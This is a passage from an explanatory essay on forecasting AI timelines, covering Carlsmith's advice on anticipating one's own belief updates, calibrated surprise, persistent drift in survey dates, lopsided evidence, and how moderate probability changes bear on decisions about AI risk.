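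Carlsmith applied the rule to himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if such systems existed. He realised he would be much more frightened than that if he actually faced them, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

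One reader of the Demski dialogue doubted short timelines because language models were bad at acting on their own, for instance at running a vending-machine business. The reader promised to put at least 75% on short timelines if models became competent at such things, and agreed that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be a reason to update. If the reader had thought there was a 50% chance of models becoming that competent, they should already have put at least 37.5% on short timelines. The following spring, METR put a model's horizon at 16 hours or more, though its tasks may be too tidy to count as realistic.

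A forecaster can be surprised repeatedly without having made a mistake. In the example with 100 milestones, each of the nine arrivals is a memorable surprise. Each year that one of the other milestones isn't reached should shift expectations slightly later, but nobody notices these small shifts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore remember only being surprised by how fast AI is moving.

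Carlsmith also describes cases, credited to Katja Grace, where your estimate of an unlikely outcome should probably rise. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. You should therefore be 80% confident that you will see no sign and that your estimate will rise to 10%. But it should not jump to 50%, because you already expected to see no sign.

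A forecast date that keeps moving in one direction is more worrying, because the date should already include the small effects of quiet years. The AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task moved earlier in three successive surveys. A forecaster who sees that pattern in their own dates, and expects it to continue, should find the assumption that keeps failing and correct it at once. In Cotra's biological anchors, that assumption was how fast training methods become more efficient. Correcting that rate changes the whole forecast, whereas taking a year or two off the date after each new model would leave the error in place.

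This advice has two limits. The first is that a future belief is worth adopting now only if it is likely to be better than the current one. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate in advance. Similarly, someone who knows polished AI demonstrations always impress them too much should not shorten their timeline today because they expect to see another next month.

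The second limit is that nobody should keep an old estimate just to be consistent. Under the rule, someone who moves from 0.1% to 20% should once have thought that move almost impossible. But if the 0.1% was never a careful estimate, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving straight to the best current view, however inconsistent this looks. He adds that mocking people who do so only makes others slower to admit their own mistakes.

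### Evidence and stakes

Some evidence is lopsided. In Marcus's wager with Brundage, for example, a win for Brundage should change people's timelines much more than a win for Marcus would. This is legitimate if the bigger change is also the less likely one.

Accepting evidence for only one side is not legitimate. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only purely theoretical arguments for comfort. If underestimating AI would be much worse than overestimating it, as people sometimes say in defence of this attitude, that is a reason to prepare for early arrival, but it does not make early arrival more probable. Homeowners likewise buy insurance because a fire would be much worse than an unnecessary premium, even if they think a fire is unlikely.

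The distinction explains how Tsvi and Demski can disagree so much about dates and still agree that research on AGI should stop. Demski puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, while Tsvi puts it at about 1%. Tsvi still supports a halt because he fears that AGI could kill everyone, and he would find even a 0.1% chance outrageous.

A moderate change in a timeline may make no difference to a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if transformative AI arrived within ten years. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of this is above 2%, so a rise from 20% to 28% doesn't affect the choice. Someone thinking of abandoning a medical degree because machines will soon replace doctors would need a probability far above 28%, so the rise doesn't affect their choice either. It matters only to people who would change their decision at some probability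 between 20% and 28%.

The size of the probability matters more when preparations compete for effort. Tsvi entered the debate because he thinks people working to reduce AI risks put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into plans that take longer to work. How to divide the effort depends on how likely the early and late dates are. High stakes can't settle it, because the stakes are just as high if AGI arrives in 2050.
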